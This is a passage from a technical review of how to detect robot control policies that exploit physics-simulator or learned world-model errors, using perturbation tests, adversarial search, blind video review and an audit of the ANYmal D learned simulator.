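where $M$, $c$ and $f$ are computed with the original parameters and $\tau_\xi$ depends on the changed parameters and the robot's state $s$. For example, suppose a joint accelerates at 50 rad/s² and its inertia rises from 0.10 to 0.12 kg m². This has the same effect as taking 1 N·m from the motor in the original simulation.

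Changing masses and friction coefficients can only produce extra torques that the engine's equations allow. If the engine has no parameter for a flexible gearbox, no choice of these values will reproduce one. Lei and colleagues likewise point out that domain randomization leaves the engine's contact solver and integrator unchanged. On one motion, the policies they trained with domain randomization in IsaacGym and IsaacSim succeeded in only 10 percent of MuJoCo runs.

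Cha and colleagues tested this limit on TOCABI, a humanoid that weighs about 100 kg. Domain randomization had varied link masses and floor friction from 60 to 140 percent of their normal values, added delays of up to 10 ms, and varied several other parameters. Widening the ranges produced the 4.7-point drop in the worked example. The team then moved the policies to MuJoCo and made changes not included in training.

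| Condition in MuJoCo | Result when told to walk at 0.8 m/s |
|---|---|
| Normal parameters | 0.42 m/s on average |
| Joint damping and friction at the training maximum | 0.17 m/s |
| Added springs in the joints | No forward progress |
| Soft, uneven ground and altered feet | All three policies fell within 6 seconds |

The policies had already lost almost half their speed under normal parameters in MuJoCo, so the added changes weren't the only cause of failure. But the small drop in IsaacGym would have poorly predicted the later results. These failures show that a test of familiar parameters can miss a serious weakness, but they don't show that the policies had exploited the simulator.

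The widened test was also less demanding than the paper suggests. It varied friction from 70 to 130 percent of normal, which the paper describes as well outside training, but the paper lists a wider training range for this policy. When training has already covered a parameter's range, a flat curve mostly confirms that training worked. The engineer learns more by varying parameters that training kept fixed, such as the gripper pads' friction in the earlier example.

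### Sound policies that break easily

Sudden drops in performance were common in an early systematic study of disturbances. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) used four learning algorithms, two of them designed for robustness, to train policies to balance a pole on a cart and to fly a simulated quadrotor. They then disturbed the trained policies' observations, actions or motion with noise, sudden steps, short impulses and repeating waves, increasing each disturbance until every policy failed. Each evaluation used 25 rollouts.

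In the cart-pole task, scores often fell steeply once a policy could no longer balance the pole. The two algorithms designed for robustness did about as well as the others, and training with noise rarely helped. Balancing the pole involves no contact between bodies, so these drops probably reflect the limits of balance rather than contact exploits.

Precise insertion can be just as sensitive. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for small changes to a USB plug that would make an insertion policy fail. They printed two of the altered plugs and ran 40 trials with each on a real arm.

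| Plug | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 96% | 90% |
| First altered plug | 25% | 22.5% |
| Second altered plug | 45% | 55% |

The policy was fragile, but it worked on the real robot with the plug it had trained on, so flagging it as an exploit would have been a false alarm. After further training on the altered shapes, success on the robot rose to 90 percent for the first altered plug and 82.5 percent for the second, which confirms that the task was possible with those shapes.

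A flip has little margin for error because the robot can't push on anything in the air. If it leaves the floor spinning 5 percent too slowly for a full flip, it lands 18 degrees short unless it tucks in its limbs to spin faster. A slightly heavier leg or a late command could cause that error on a real robot too.

### A matched comparison

To separate a fragile policy from an exploit, the engineer can compare the effects of a physical change and a numerical one, such as a lower cap on depenetration speed or a finer time step. The real world has no depenetration setting, so a sound policy has no particular reason to depend on it. The comparison is fair only if both changes disturb ordinary behavior about equally. To check this, the engineer can run a reference controller for the same task, preferably one that already works on the robot, and adjust both changes until they lower its success by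 the same amount.

The table shows how three policies might then differ, using invented success rates.

| Controller | Original | Friction 5% lower | Gentler depenetration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 96% | 90% | 91% |
| Fragile but sound | 92% | 61% | 64% |
| Relies on depenetration | 93% | 88% | 12% |
| Relies on exact friction | 93% | 20% | 89% |

The fragile policy performs worse both when friction is lower and when the engine corrects overlaps more gently. The policy that relies on depenetration tolerates the lower friction but fails under the gentler correction. The can test by Zhou and colleagues showed a similar contrast between extra mass and gentler depenetration, although the two changes weren't matched.

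A policy that relies on exact friction can be hard to tell from a sound one that is sensitive only to friction. The way to distinguish them is to check how much the parameter varies in reality. If success collapses when friction changes by 0.02, and friction on the laboratory floor varies by 0.3, the policy depends on a constant that exists only in the simulator. The USB policy, by contrast, depended on the plug's shape, which manufacturers keep nearly constant.

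### Searching for the worst parameters

Random variation can miss a rare combination that makes a policy fail. Adversarial search looks for it directly:

$$\xi^{*}=\arg\min_{\xi\in\Xi}S(\xi)$$

where $\Xi$ is the set of changes that the engineer considers realistic. Goel and colleagues searched over object shapes in this way. Their program moves selected points on an object's surface, bends the rest of the shape to follow, and runs the unchanged policy in IsaacGym. It keeps the shapes with the lowest success, alters a random subset of their points and repeats. For a program that plans grasps, the search reduced success on 22 household objects by an average of 76 percent relative to the original shapes. With a limit on how far the points could move, the reduction was 58 percent.

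A search can also change its attack during the rollout. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained a second policy to make a four-legged robot fall by pushing it with up to 100 N along each horizontal axis. Four standard tests with random pushes caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while the trained attacker succeeded every time. Of 100 volunteers with a robotics background who tried to topple the robot in simulation, only three succeeded within the five minutes allowed.

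The team then attacked a much more robust policy with false orientation readings, unfavorable movement commands and small forces on the feet. None of the three made the robot fall on its own within the chosen limits, but any two together did. This is another reason to vary parameters together.

Domain randomization doesn't necessarily protect a policy from such a search. In *Keep on Going* (2025), a study of humanoid robots, a learned attack defeated policies trained with domain randomization, even though the attack and the randomization used the same kinds and sizes of disturbance.

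A successful attack is weak evidence of an exploit, because a thorough search may find a way to make almost any policy fail. The smallest change that causes failure is more informative, especially if it lies well within the measured uncertainty. For physics exploits, the search should usually hold each mass, friction coefficient and delay constant during a rollout, since a real robot's mass doesn't change from moment to moment.

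Searching for the worst setting also makes a policy look more fragile than it is. If a policy's true success rate is 90 percent at each of 200 settings, and the engineer runs 20 rollouts at each, the worst setting will usually show only 13 or 14 successes by chance. New rollouts at that setting would succeed about 90 percent of the time.

### Does robustness in simulation predict hardware success?

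Simulation can predict the effect of a specific change quite well, as it did for the altered USB plugs. Shi and colleagues found similar agreement between simulation and reality for their attack on orientation readings and movement commands. In both, the robot lost its balance with orientation errors of up to 3 degrees but stayed up when the errors were limited to 2 degrees.

*Colosseum V2* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation policies, compared one policy in simulation and on hardware across five tasks and seven kinds of change. The success rates in percent roughly followed

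$$S_{\text{sim}}=0.86\,S_{\text{real}}+15.1,$$

so a policy that succeeded half the time on hardware would be expected to score about 58 percent in simulation. After dividing each result by the success rate without a change, the two settings differed by 12.3 points on average. That is accurate enough to notice a collapse, but not to trust a drop of 5 points.

Simulation can still miss many failures. Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, altered the camera images of a small wheeled robot and compared 120 cases in simulation and reality. Of the 61 cases that failed in simulation, 58 also failed on the robot. The robot failed in 86 cases altogether, so simulation missed 28 failures. The changes affected images rather than physics, so these rates may not apply to masses or friction.

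Cha and colleagues' hardware trials show how much it matters which conditions are changed in simulation. The policies trained with domain randomization walked on the laboratory's uneven, slippery floor, but the policy from every training run fell on a 6 cm gym mat. The simulated test with soft ground had pointed to this weakness, while the test with slightly wider parameter ranges had not.

None of these studies included a policy known to rely on a simulator error, so they don't show how many exploits a perturbation test catches. Training policies in simulators with deliberate errors, as suggested for testing a second engine, could measure this. The test might expose most exploits that depend on an exact friction value but almost none that rely on a physically impossible motor.

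## Expert review of rollout videos

A person watching a rollout can notice an error that nobody has written a check for. One of the SimuGuard researchers watched 100 RoboLab rollouts that the detector had passed and saw one in which a remote control was stuck to a gripper that had already opened. SimuGuard checks for sudden motion, so it missed this. Zhou and colleagues used that rollout to write their rule for stuck objects.

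### What a trained viewer looks for

Each of these signs can come from a simulator error, but each also has an innocent explanation.

| What the viewer sees | Possible simulator error | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A foot slides while it carries weight | Too little friction | The real floor is just as slippery |
| A foot or object hovers | A contact force that acts across a gap | The drawn shape is slightly smaller than the real part |
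| A limb vibrates | Energy from depenetration or large time steps | Controller gains that would also shake the real robot |
| An object hangs from an open gripper | A contact that sticks | A handle hooked over one finger |
| An object moves without a visible cause | An ejection | The robot's arm hides the cause from the camera |

A viewer can take the situation into account, which is hard to do with a threshold. For example, a limit on sliding distance gives the same result for a foot that slides 20 mm during a fast turn, which is unremarkable, and one that slides 20 mm while the robot is standing still, which is suspicious.

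### What a video leaves out

A video at 30 frames per second shows one frame every 33 ms, or about one for every eight 4 ms physics steps. The can that left its basket at 22 m/s would travel 73 cm between two frames. The viewer sees it resting in the basket and then in the air, but not the contact that launched it. Slowing the video down doesn't reveal the contact because the file has no frames in between.

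Reviewers also can't see small overlaps in a video. If an image 1,920 pixels wide covers 2 m, each pixel covers about 1 mm. The overlap limit suggested earlier for a peg with 0.5 mm of clearance is 0.1 mm, or about a tenth of a pixel, and the hole hides the overlap from view.

Rollout videos don't show torque. The hopping robot with the unrealistic motor rises 55 cm instead of 24 cm, but it just looks like a good jump.

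Friction, weight and similar properties are only partly visible. In *Physion-Eval* (2026), untrained viewers often noticed physical errors in AI-generated videos. In the first-person videos, they were best at noticing errors in how things deform, break or mix, and worse with friction, heat and flowing material.

*PhysicsLENS* (Milkey, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) tested hidden properties more directly. It gave video generators a picture of a robot's task and a text stating something the picture didn't show, such as tea as thick as molasses. Human raters found 47 of the 119 videos physically plausible, but 34 of those 47 ignored the stated property. One generator, whose robots often barely moved, produced 21 of the 34. Half of the other generators' plausible videos also ignored the property. Reviewers could likewise find a rollout video convincing when the simulated gripper has the wrong friction.

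### How well people notice wrong motion

In *Perceptual Metrics for Character Animation*, Reitsma and Pollard (2003) added errors to animated human jumps. Viewers noticed errors in horizontal speed more easily than errors in vertical speed, and added acceleration more easily than added deceleration. A reviewer may therefore be better at spotting a robot that drifts sideways in the air than one that rises too fast.

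In *Evaluating the visual fidelity of physically based animations*, O'Sullivan, Dingliana and colleagues showed people collisions between simple objects. They adjusted each error until a viewer accepted the motion as natural about half the time. On average, viewers accepted a delay of 60 ms between the impact and the response, which is fifteen physics steps of 4 ms. Viewers also accepted much larger gaps between the objects when the camera angle hid them, and were worse at judging errors in spin than errors in speed.

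In those collisions, viewers accepted extra speed more readily than lost speed, which seems to contradict the result for jumps. *Perceptual Evaluation of Motion Editing for Realistic Throwing Animations* (2014) suggests that which error viewers accept more readily depends on the scene. Viewers were less tolerant of a release that was too slow when a human figure threw the ball, but less tolerant of one that was too fast when a ramp launched it. Applying a threshold from any of these studies to robots would be risky.

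Sliding feet are easier to see. *Perceptual evaluation of footskate cleanup* (Pražák, Hoyet and O'Sullivan, 2011) found that viewers could notice slides of less than 21 mm in most conditions. But even simple camera motion may mask slipping, according to *Perceptual thresholds for foot slipping in animated characters*, so a fixed camera is better for review than one that follows the robot.

Most studies of how well people notice errors in simulated motion used animated people or plain objects. *Effect of Character Animacy and Preparatory Motion on Perceptual Magnitude of Errors* (Reitsma, Andrews and Pollard, 2008) found that viewers were more sensitive to some errors when the character looked more human. Reviewers may therefore miss more errors on a four-legged robot or an arm than on a humanoid, although robotics engineers have experience that ordinary viewers lack.

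### When people checked SimuGuard's flags

Zhou and colleagues cut 60 clips from rollouts of the task of placing a can in a basket. Forty centered on an event SimuGuard had flagged. The other 20 were "hard negatives", harmless clips that resembled ejections. Each showed either the fastest object motion in a rollout without an event, or motion that the detector had initially marked as a possible event but never confirmed.

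Five robotics engineers watched the clips in random order, without knowing where each came from. Each engineer rated every clip independently, and the group then settled disagreements by discussion. They judged 37 of the 40 flagged clips physically implausible, and none of the 20 hard negatives. With so few clips, the true rates could be from about 80 to 97 percent for flagged clips and from 0 to 16 percent for hard negatives. The study reports only the labels the engineers agreed on, not how often they disagreed at first.

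The engineers also judged that the robot had been acting sensibly before the event in 38 of the 40 flagged clips. That check suits a benchmark meant to find failures that weren't the policy's fault. An engineer looking for exploits should also ask whether the strange motion helped the robot succeed.

SimuGuard's flags were much less reliable on two other benchmarks. One of the researchers watched 100 flagged rollouts from RoboLab and 100 from RoboDojo. After weighting each kind of flag by how common it was, the team estimated that only 26 percent of the flags on RoboLab and 30 percent on RoboDojo marked real artifacts. This review wasn't blind, because the researcher answered different questions about flagged and unflagged rollouts, but the difference from the can task is too large for that alone to explain. On RoboLab, many flags came from a shelf rack that slid on the table or from fruit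 that started out overlapping its plate, and only 1 of the 39 such flags that the researcher checked marked a real artifact. People therefore need to check a detector again on each new task, even if it was accurate on an earlier one.

The flags save reviewers a lot of viewing, even though most are false alarms. SimuGuard flagged 764 of the 4,800 RoboLab rollouts, and about 200 of those (26 percent) contained a real artifact. The stuck remote control was the only artifact in the unflagged sample. It was in one of 50 clips sampled from one policy's 1,904 unflagged rollouts, so the detector probably missed about 38. Including those, roughly 5 percent of all rollouts had an artifact. A reviewer would have to watch about 20 random rollouts to find one, but only about four flagged rollouts.

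However, the estimate of 38 misses rests on a single clip. The sample is also consistent with misses in 10 percent of that policy's unflagged rollouts, or nearly 200. Reviewers who watched only flagged clips would have no way to estimate the number of misses.

The type of flag can help reviewers decide what to watch first. On RoboDojo, 15 of 18 checked flags were real artifacts when the reported overlap grew faster than the bodies moved, compared with 8 of 62 when the overlap was shallower than 3 mm. Skipping the shallow-overlap flags would raise the share of flags that are real artifacts from 30 to 65 percent, but would miss 29 percent of the real artifacts that SimuGuard flagged.

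### Vision-language models as reviewers

Vision-language models, which take both images and text, could watch far more rollouts than people can. Milkey and colleagues compared ten of them with human ratings of 439 generated robot videos. They measured agreement by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random plausible video above a random implausible one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

The models averaged 0.53 when the researchers asked only whether a video was physically plausible. They did better when the question listed specific errors, such as objects that float, vanish, pass through each other or move without contact. On videos without a hidden property, Qwen3-VL-32B's score rose from 0.55 to 0.75. An evaluator that combined all ten models with measurements of the motion reached 0.72 across all the videos.

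Models that haven't been tuned to judge physical plausibility tend to classify every video as plausible. In *TRAVL* (2025), LLaVA-NeXT correctly identified only 3.3 percent of implausible videos. Extra training raised this to 52.7 percent, but the model then misclassified more of the plausible videos as implausible.

How often people agree with each other is a sensible standard for these scores, because people also disagree. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026), annotators compared pairs of videos and chose the more physically correct one. A structured evaluator matched their choices 7.5 percentage points more often than a vision-language model asked directly, but 5.4 points less often than the annotators matched each other.

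*Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems* (2025) is closer to robot simulation because it looks for failures in software built on physics engines. With the paper's best prompt, Google's Gemini gave judgments that correlated with human judgments at 0.68. One older method for detecting unusual video was 50 percent accurate and found no failures.

The other three tests used mostly AI-generated videos, in which objects may vanish or change shape. Those errors are rare in physics engines, so the agreement figures may not apply to rollouts. The models also receive few frames. Milkey and colleagues showed them eight per video, and the judge in *WBench* (2026) gets two per second, or one for every 125 physics steps of 4 ms. An ejected can might leave the picture between two frames.

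For now, a vision-language model is best used as another way to choose clips for people to review. It should get closely spaced frames around each suspicious event and a list of specific errors to look for. The engineer should first test it on clips that people have already rated.

### Strange motion that is physically possible

Reviewers can also raise false alarms when a motion looks wrong only because it is unfamiliar. *PP-Motion* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows with two computer-generated human motions that appearance can mislead in both directions. One looks realistic but ends in a fall when simulated in a physics engine, while the other looks odd but runs without trouble. The example uses the engine to determine which motion is possible, so it can't settle cases where the engine's own accuracy is in doubt.

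Reviewers can also mistake a feasible motion for a physics exploit because many robots have joints that turn further than a person's. A humanoid, for example, may stand up in a way that no human could.

Small robots also look too fast. An object takes 0.29 seconds to fall 40 cm but only 0.14 seconds to fall 10 cm. If a robot one quarter as tall as a person fills the screen, its natural falls and leg swings look about twice as fast as a person's. Reviewers can compare the robot's motion with that of a ball dropped next to it.

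Reviews are more useful when reviewers say what is impossible about a motion. An engineer can check "The box sped up while nothing touched it" against the contact log, but can't do that with "No animal walks like that." An odd gait alone is a poor reason to cancel a hardware trial if the energy, force and actuator checks all find nothing.

### A review protocol

The numbers below would suit a policy with about 1,000 recorded rollouts.

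1. **Choose the clips.** Take 40 flagged rollouts and 60 random unflagged ones. Add 10 from a policy that already works on the real robot and 10 with a deliberate simulator error, then shuffle all 120.
2. **Render them again.** Use the logged positions to draw one frame for every physics step. With 4 ms steps this gives 250 frames per second, which run ten times slower than real time when played at 25. Use two fixed cameras and a floor grid, and show each clip at normal speed first.
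3. **Rate them blind.** Three reviewers work alone, without knowing the policy, its score or whether a detector flagged the clip. They answer "plausible", "implausible" or "cannot tell", and note the time, the body and the reason.
4. **Add overlays and rate again.** Draw contact forces as arrows, averaged over 20 ms and scaled by the object's weight. Color each joint by how close its torque is to the real motor's limit at that speed. Keep the first answers, because a large red arrow can itself make a motion look wrong.
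5. **Save every rating before any discussion.**

The 60 unflagged clips help set an upper limit on the share of unflagged rollouts that contain a visible error. If that share is 5 percent, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one of the 60 clips will show an error. The clips from the working policy show how often the reviewers raise false alarms, and the deliberate errors test how often they miss a real problem. If they catch only 4 of the 10 deliberate errors, their approval is weak evidence that the policy is sound.

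Raw agreement between reviewers can look better than it is, because most clips are harmless and two people who nearly always answer "plausible" will usually agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of clips on which two reviewers agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each reviewer gave as many "implausible" answers as before but assigned them to clips at random. Suppose two reviewers agree on 85 of 100 clips, and one calls 23 implausible and the other 22. They would agree on about 65 by chance, so $\kappa$ is 0.57. A low $\kappa$ on one kind of clip, such as those showing sliding feet, may mean that the instructions are unclear or that the video doesn't show enough to decide.

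When reviewers disagree about a clip, the engineer should record the disagreement and run the numerical checks on that clip. The engineer should also compare successful and failed rollouts. If reviewers find the same strange motion in 20 of 25 randomly chosen successes but only 2 of 25 failures, the policy may depend on that motion, and the engineer should replay those 20 successes with the suspected physics error removed.

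## Policies trained inside a neural-network simulator

Some engineers replace the physics engine with a neural network that learns from recordings how a robot moves. This simulator, often called a world model, can capture effects that are hard to write as equations and can run much faster than a physics engine. But it makes its own errors, and a policy trained inside it can exploit them.

### How the network produces a rollout

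Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Robotic World Model*, trained a network to simulate the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The network reads the robot's last 32 states and joint commands and predicts its state 20 ms later. To continue the rollout, it adds this prediction to its history and predicts again:

$$\hat s_{t+1}=f(\hat s_{t-31},\dots,\hat s_t,\;a_{t-31},\dots,a_t)$$

Here $\hat s$ is a state and $a$ is a command. During training, the policy chooses each new command from the predicted state, in runs of 100 steps, or 2 seconds of predicted motion.

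An error in one prediction affects all later ones. If it grows by 3 percent per step, it is 19 times as large after 100 steps. To limit this growth, Li and colleagues train the network on eight consecutive steps of its own predictions instead of one.

A physics engine's errors come from its equations and code, so an engineer knows roughly what to look for, whereas a neural network has no contact solver and its errors depend on how it extrapolates from its data. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the camera images of a G1 humanoid lifting a box. Policies trained inside it found two ways to score without grasping the box. In one, the box teleported into the hand when the arm took up a lifting pose. In the other, the box moved toward a distant hand as if an invisible force were pulling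 it.

### Which checks still have inputs

The ANYmal network's state contains the body's velocity and rotation rate, the direction of gravity, and the angle, speed and torque of each joint. The network also predicts whether the feet and knees touch something, but not how hard, which limits the available checks.

| Check | Use with this network |
|---|---|
| Replay in a physics engine | Works, because the policy still outputs joint commands |
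| Finer time steps | Not possible, because the network only predicts 20 ms ahead |
| Agreement of positions and speeds | Works for the joints |
| Energy | Approximate, with masses from the robot file |
| Motor limits | Works on predicted torques, which may be wrong |
| Overlap with the floor | Lacks the body's height |
| Contact force and friction | Lacks the forces |
| Changed mass or friction | Lacks a setting to change |

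Replay in a physics engine is the most useful check because the engine supplies the missing contacts and forces, and the engineer can then apply the other checks to the new rollout.

Agreement between positions and speeds needs only the network's own output. For a joint with angle $q$ and speed $v$, one version of the residual is

$$r=q_{t+1}-q_t-h\,\frac{v_t+v_{t+1}}{2}$$

where $h$ is the step length. A joint turning at 2 rad/s should move 0.04 rad in 20 ms. If the network predicts 0.07 rad, the residual is 0.03 rad.

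A small residual doesn't prove that the physics is right, since a robot that glides across the floor with motionless legs would also have one. In *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) tested a related measure on DreamerV3, a widely used world model, with a simulated two-legged walker. Over 16 steps, the measure was about 180 times as high in imagined motion as in the physics engine. When they lowered the floor's friction to 0.2, the policy's reward in the engine fell below half its normal value, but the measure for imagined motion hardly changed. The model's predictions may not depend on friction, or the five observed steps it started from may have been too few to reveal the change.

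An energy audit can expose some impossible motions even without contact forces, such as a robot rising higher than its motors' work allows. But the network also predicts the torques, so a wrong torque could hide the extra energy. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (Bao, 2026) found an energy-like quantity in models trained on pendulum videos. The quantity should have stayed constant but drifted during predicted motion, and correcting the drift reduced the prediction error.

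If an object's mass is unknown, *IMPLY* (2026) offers a way to infer the mass and friction that best explain several pushes generated by the neural-network simulator. These estimates can be consistent even if the simulator's predictions don't depend on the object, so the method also needs real pushes for comparison. Two real pushes were enough to detect this failure.

### Auditing the ANYmal D simulator

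In November 2026, the independent researcher Joyjeet Singh published *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, which tests the ANYmal network and its follow-up. Singh worked without a GPU, mostly on a 2017 laptop, and measured 101 trained simulators, 200 compressed copies and 38 simulators with other network designs. Before training any of them, Singh rebuilt the original network so that its outputs, losses and gradients exactly matched those of the released code.

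The released recording contains 200 seconds of simulated trotting on flat ground. Singh's main rebuilt simulators were trained on about 8,000 steps of it, while the original paper reports training on 6 million steps.

To test policies, Singh built a MuJoCo model of the robot by hand from the manufacturer's description. The original simulation used a learned actuator model that Singh couldn't obtain, so Singh fitted a position controller with a 20 ms delay to the recorded torques. In the MuJoCo model, the original authors' walking policy fell in 1 of 80 episodes and followed its speed commands about as accurately as in the recording. The MuJoCo model is therefore less likely to be the cause when other policies fall, though this result doesn't show that the model matches a real robot.

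### Simulators trained without a fall

In a pilot, Singh trained policies inside the released simulator and three rebuilt ones, then ran them in MuJoCo.

| Simulator used for training | Imagined score | Episodes with a fall in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 2.07 | 10% |
| Rebuilt, first | 5.13 | 100% |
| Rebuilt, second | 3.95 | 100% |
| Rebuilt, third | 3.79 | 100% |

Inside the rebuilt simulators, at most one of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall. The same policies fell in all 80 MuJoCo episodes. The recording contained no falls, so the networks had no examples of what leads to one. Even when Singh gave them the true motion up to the moment of prediction, they predicted at most 12 percent of the falls that occurred within the next 0.2 seconds.

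The failed policies' imagined states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the original authors' policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy trained in the released simulator. When Singh tested that simulator on eight falls by its own policy, it predicted none of them, so fall prediction can't fully explain the difference. Perhaps its policy stayed closer to motions that the network predicted well.

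If MuJoCo stands in for the real robot, the failed policies count as exploits. They scored well because the network simulated the robot as upright when it should have fallen.

*MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot world models, describes a related error called "optimism bias", in which a model predicts success even for actions that should fail. Before training a policy, an engineer can check for this bias by taking commands that caused falls in a physics engine, running them in the neural-network simulator, and counting how many of the falls it reproduces.

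### Better prediction and worse walking

Singh then trained new simulators on 6 million steps from the MuJoCo model, including some from policies that often fell. The table compares the most accurate of these with the released simulator on MuJoCo motion that neither had trained on.

| Test | Released simulator | New simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Error 1 step ahead | 0.122 | 0.087 |
| Error 8 steps ahead | 0.149 | 0.124 |
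| Error 100 steps ahead | 0.354 | 0.280 |
| Error 368 steps ahead | 0.718 | 1.616 |
| Imagined falls by the original authors' policy | 0% | 39% |

The new simulator was more accurate over the 100 steps that policy training uses, but a policy that walks well in MuJoCo often fell inside it. Singh trained policies in a version of the simulator that had received half as much training, and they didn't walk either. Singh attributes part of the problem to badly scaled data and too little training.

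In a more controlled experiment, Singh briefly trained the released simulator on MuJoCo data and tested 18 of the resulting copies. All 18 predicted MuJoCo motion 1 and 8 steps ahead better than the original did, but policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk. At the original learning rate, 20 training steps were enough to cause this failure.

One likely reason is that prediction tests follow recorded motion, while training pushes the policy toward whatever the simulator rewards. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends testing whether a policy can exploit imagined contacts or mistakes about when an episode ends, because passive tests can miss these errors.

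Testing only short predictions can also miss errors that grow over time. In another of Singh's comparisons, simulators trained only on true previous states had 10 percent less error one step ahead than those trained on their own predictions, but twice as much error after 100 steps. Singh's experiments don't establish which cause mattered most for walking.

### An uncertainty estimate with the wrong scale

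The follow-up system tries to keep policies away from unreliable predictions. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, gave the network five outputs that each predict the next state, and subtracted their disagreement $u$ from the reward:

$$\tilde r=r-\lambda u$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or below, policies exploited the model and failed when tested outside it. At 2 or above, they often stood still. A value of 1 worked best.

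Singh found that disagreement among the network's five outputs ranked prediction errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps. But only 4.6 percent of outcomes were within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with the 68 percent expected from an accurate uncertainty estimate. The outputs share most of the network and continue from the same averaged prediction, so they can all be wrong together.

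The estimate would have to be 6.6 times as large after one step and 31 times as large after 100 steps to cover 68 percent of outcomes. A larger $\lambda$ can correct a constant factor, but not one that grows during the rollout.

The scale of disagreement also differs between simulators. While the original authors' policy walked, average disagreement was 0.46 in the released simulator and 1.08 to 2.04 in the simulators trained from scratch on MuJoCo data. In one of the simulators trained from scratch, a new policy learned to end each imagined episode after a single step, because the penalty for continuing outweighed the reward for walking. Differences in disagreement might also explain why some of the fine-tuned copies produced worse policies, but Singh didn't test this.

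### Running a trusted policy inside the simulator

The most promising check in the audit is a "walk test", which takes a policy already known to walk and runs it in the learned simulator. It measures how well the policy follows its commands and how much the network's five outputs disagree. Singh compared these measurements with how well newly trained policies walked in MuJoCo, across the released simulator and its 18 fine-tuned copies. The rank correlations were 0.79 and 0.84, while prediction error 8 steps ahead ranked the simulators partly in reverse order.

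This was a secondary test, and the main comparisons Singh planned in advance were inconclusive. All 19 simulators came from the same original, so the walk test may only measure how much each copy differed from it. A team with a new robot may also have no trusted policy to run.

The residual between predicted joint angles and speeds ranked whole simulators well by their long-range prediction error. However, a combined score based on such checks was no better than chance at detecting when a particular prediction had gone wrong during a rollout. Forcing the predicted angles to match the speeds made the error after 368 steps 2.3 times as large.

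The audit covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, using simulated data and no hardware. The laptop limited policy training to 500 updates in most tests. In the main comparison of the released simulator and its compressed copies, even the best policies fell in 31 to 45 percent of episodes. The failures are therefore weak evidence about what larger training runs can achieve.

### Learned simulators whose policies worked on robots

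The original ANYmal system produced policies that ran on a real ANYmal D and a G1 humanoid. *SuperMimic* (Liao, Shao and colleagues, October 2026) trained a G1 policy to imitate a large library of human motions. Its training repeats three stages: the policy collects new data in MuJoCo Warp, the network learns from that data, and the policy practices on 32 steps (0.64 seconds) predicted by the network. If the policy starts to exploit a network error, the next round of data shows what MuJoCo Warp does in that situation. Singh's rebuilt simulators learned from a fixed recording and had no such correction.

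Liao and colleagues then ran the policy in the physics engine on 129,514 motions. It failed on 25 after three hours of training on one GPU, and on none after 9.8 hours on two GPUs. This is strong evidence that the policy doesn't depend on the network's errors, but it can't rule out exploits of the engine that supplied the training data. The test used motions from training and counted a failure only when the robot's height or tilt was far from the target, so a policy that let a foot slide could still pass. The team demonstrated a skipping jump, a side roll and two flips on the real G1, but didn't report how many trials it ran.

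Li and colleagues trained a policy from about one hour of data from a real ANYmal robot walking without a fall, then ran the policy on the robot. They argue that the uncertainty penalty can keep a policy close to such safe data. But they found that this wasn't enough for fully stable training, partly because the data had no contact labels, and they recommend adding simulated data.

In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected data by running several policies on a two-legged robot, including unfinished and noisy ones. They warn that data from a single policy leads to "plausible-but-wrong" predictions elsewhere. Their network learned in simulation, where falls do no damage, to predict contacts and failures. They tested the adapted policies on the robot with a payload of up to 80 percent of its weight and on an oily floor.

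Unusually, Amigo and colleagues ran exploiting policies on the real G1 to record what happened. Seven rounds added 4.4 hours of data to the original 16.5, and a policy trained in the corrected simulator lifted the box in 8 of 10 trials. The policy could change each joint target by at most 0.02 rad ten times a second, which probably made these runs much safer than they would be with a jumping robot.

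Few of these projects report enough hardware trials to estimate how often a policy fails. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) gives clearer figures than most, from ten 60-second trials on each of two four-legged robots. Neither robot fell, and tracking errors were within about 10 percent of a controller trained for that robot. With no falls in 20 trials, the true fall rate could still be as high as about one in seven, at 95 percent confidence.
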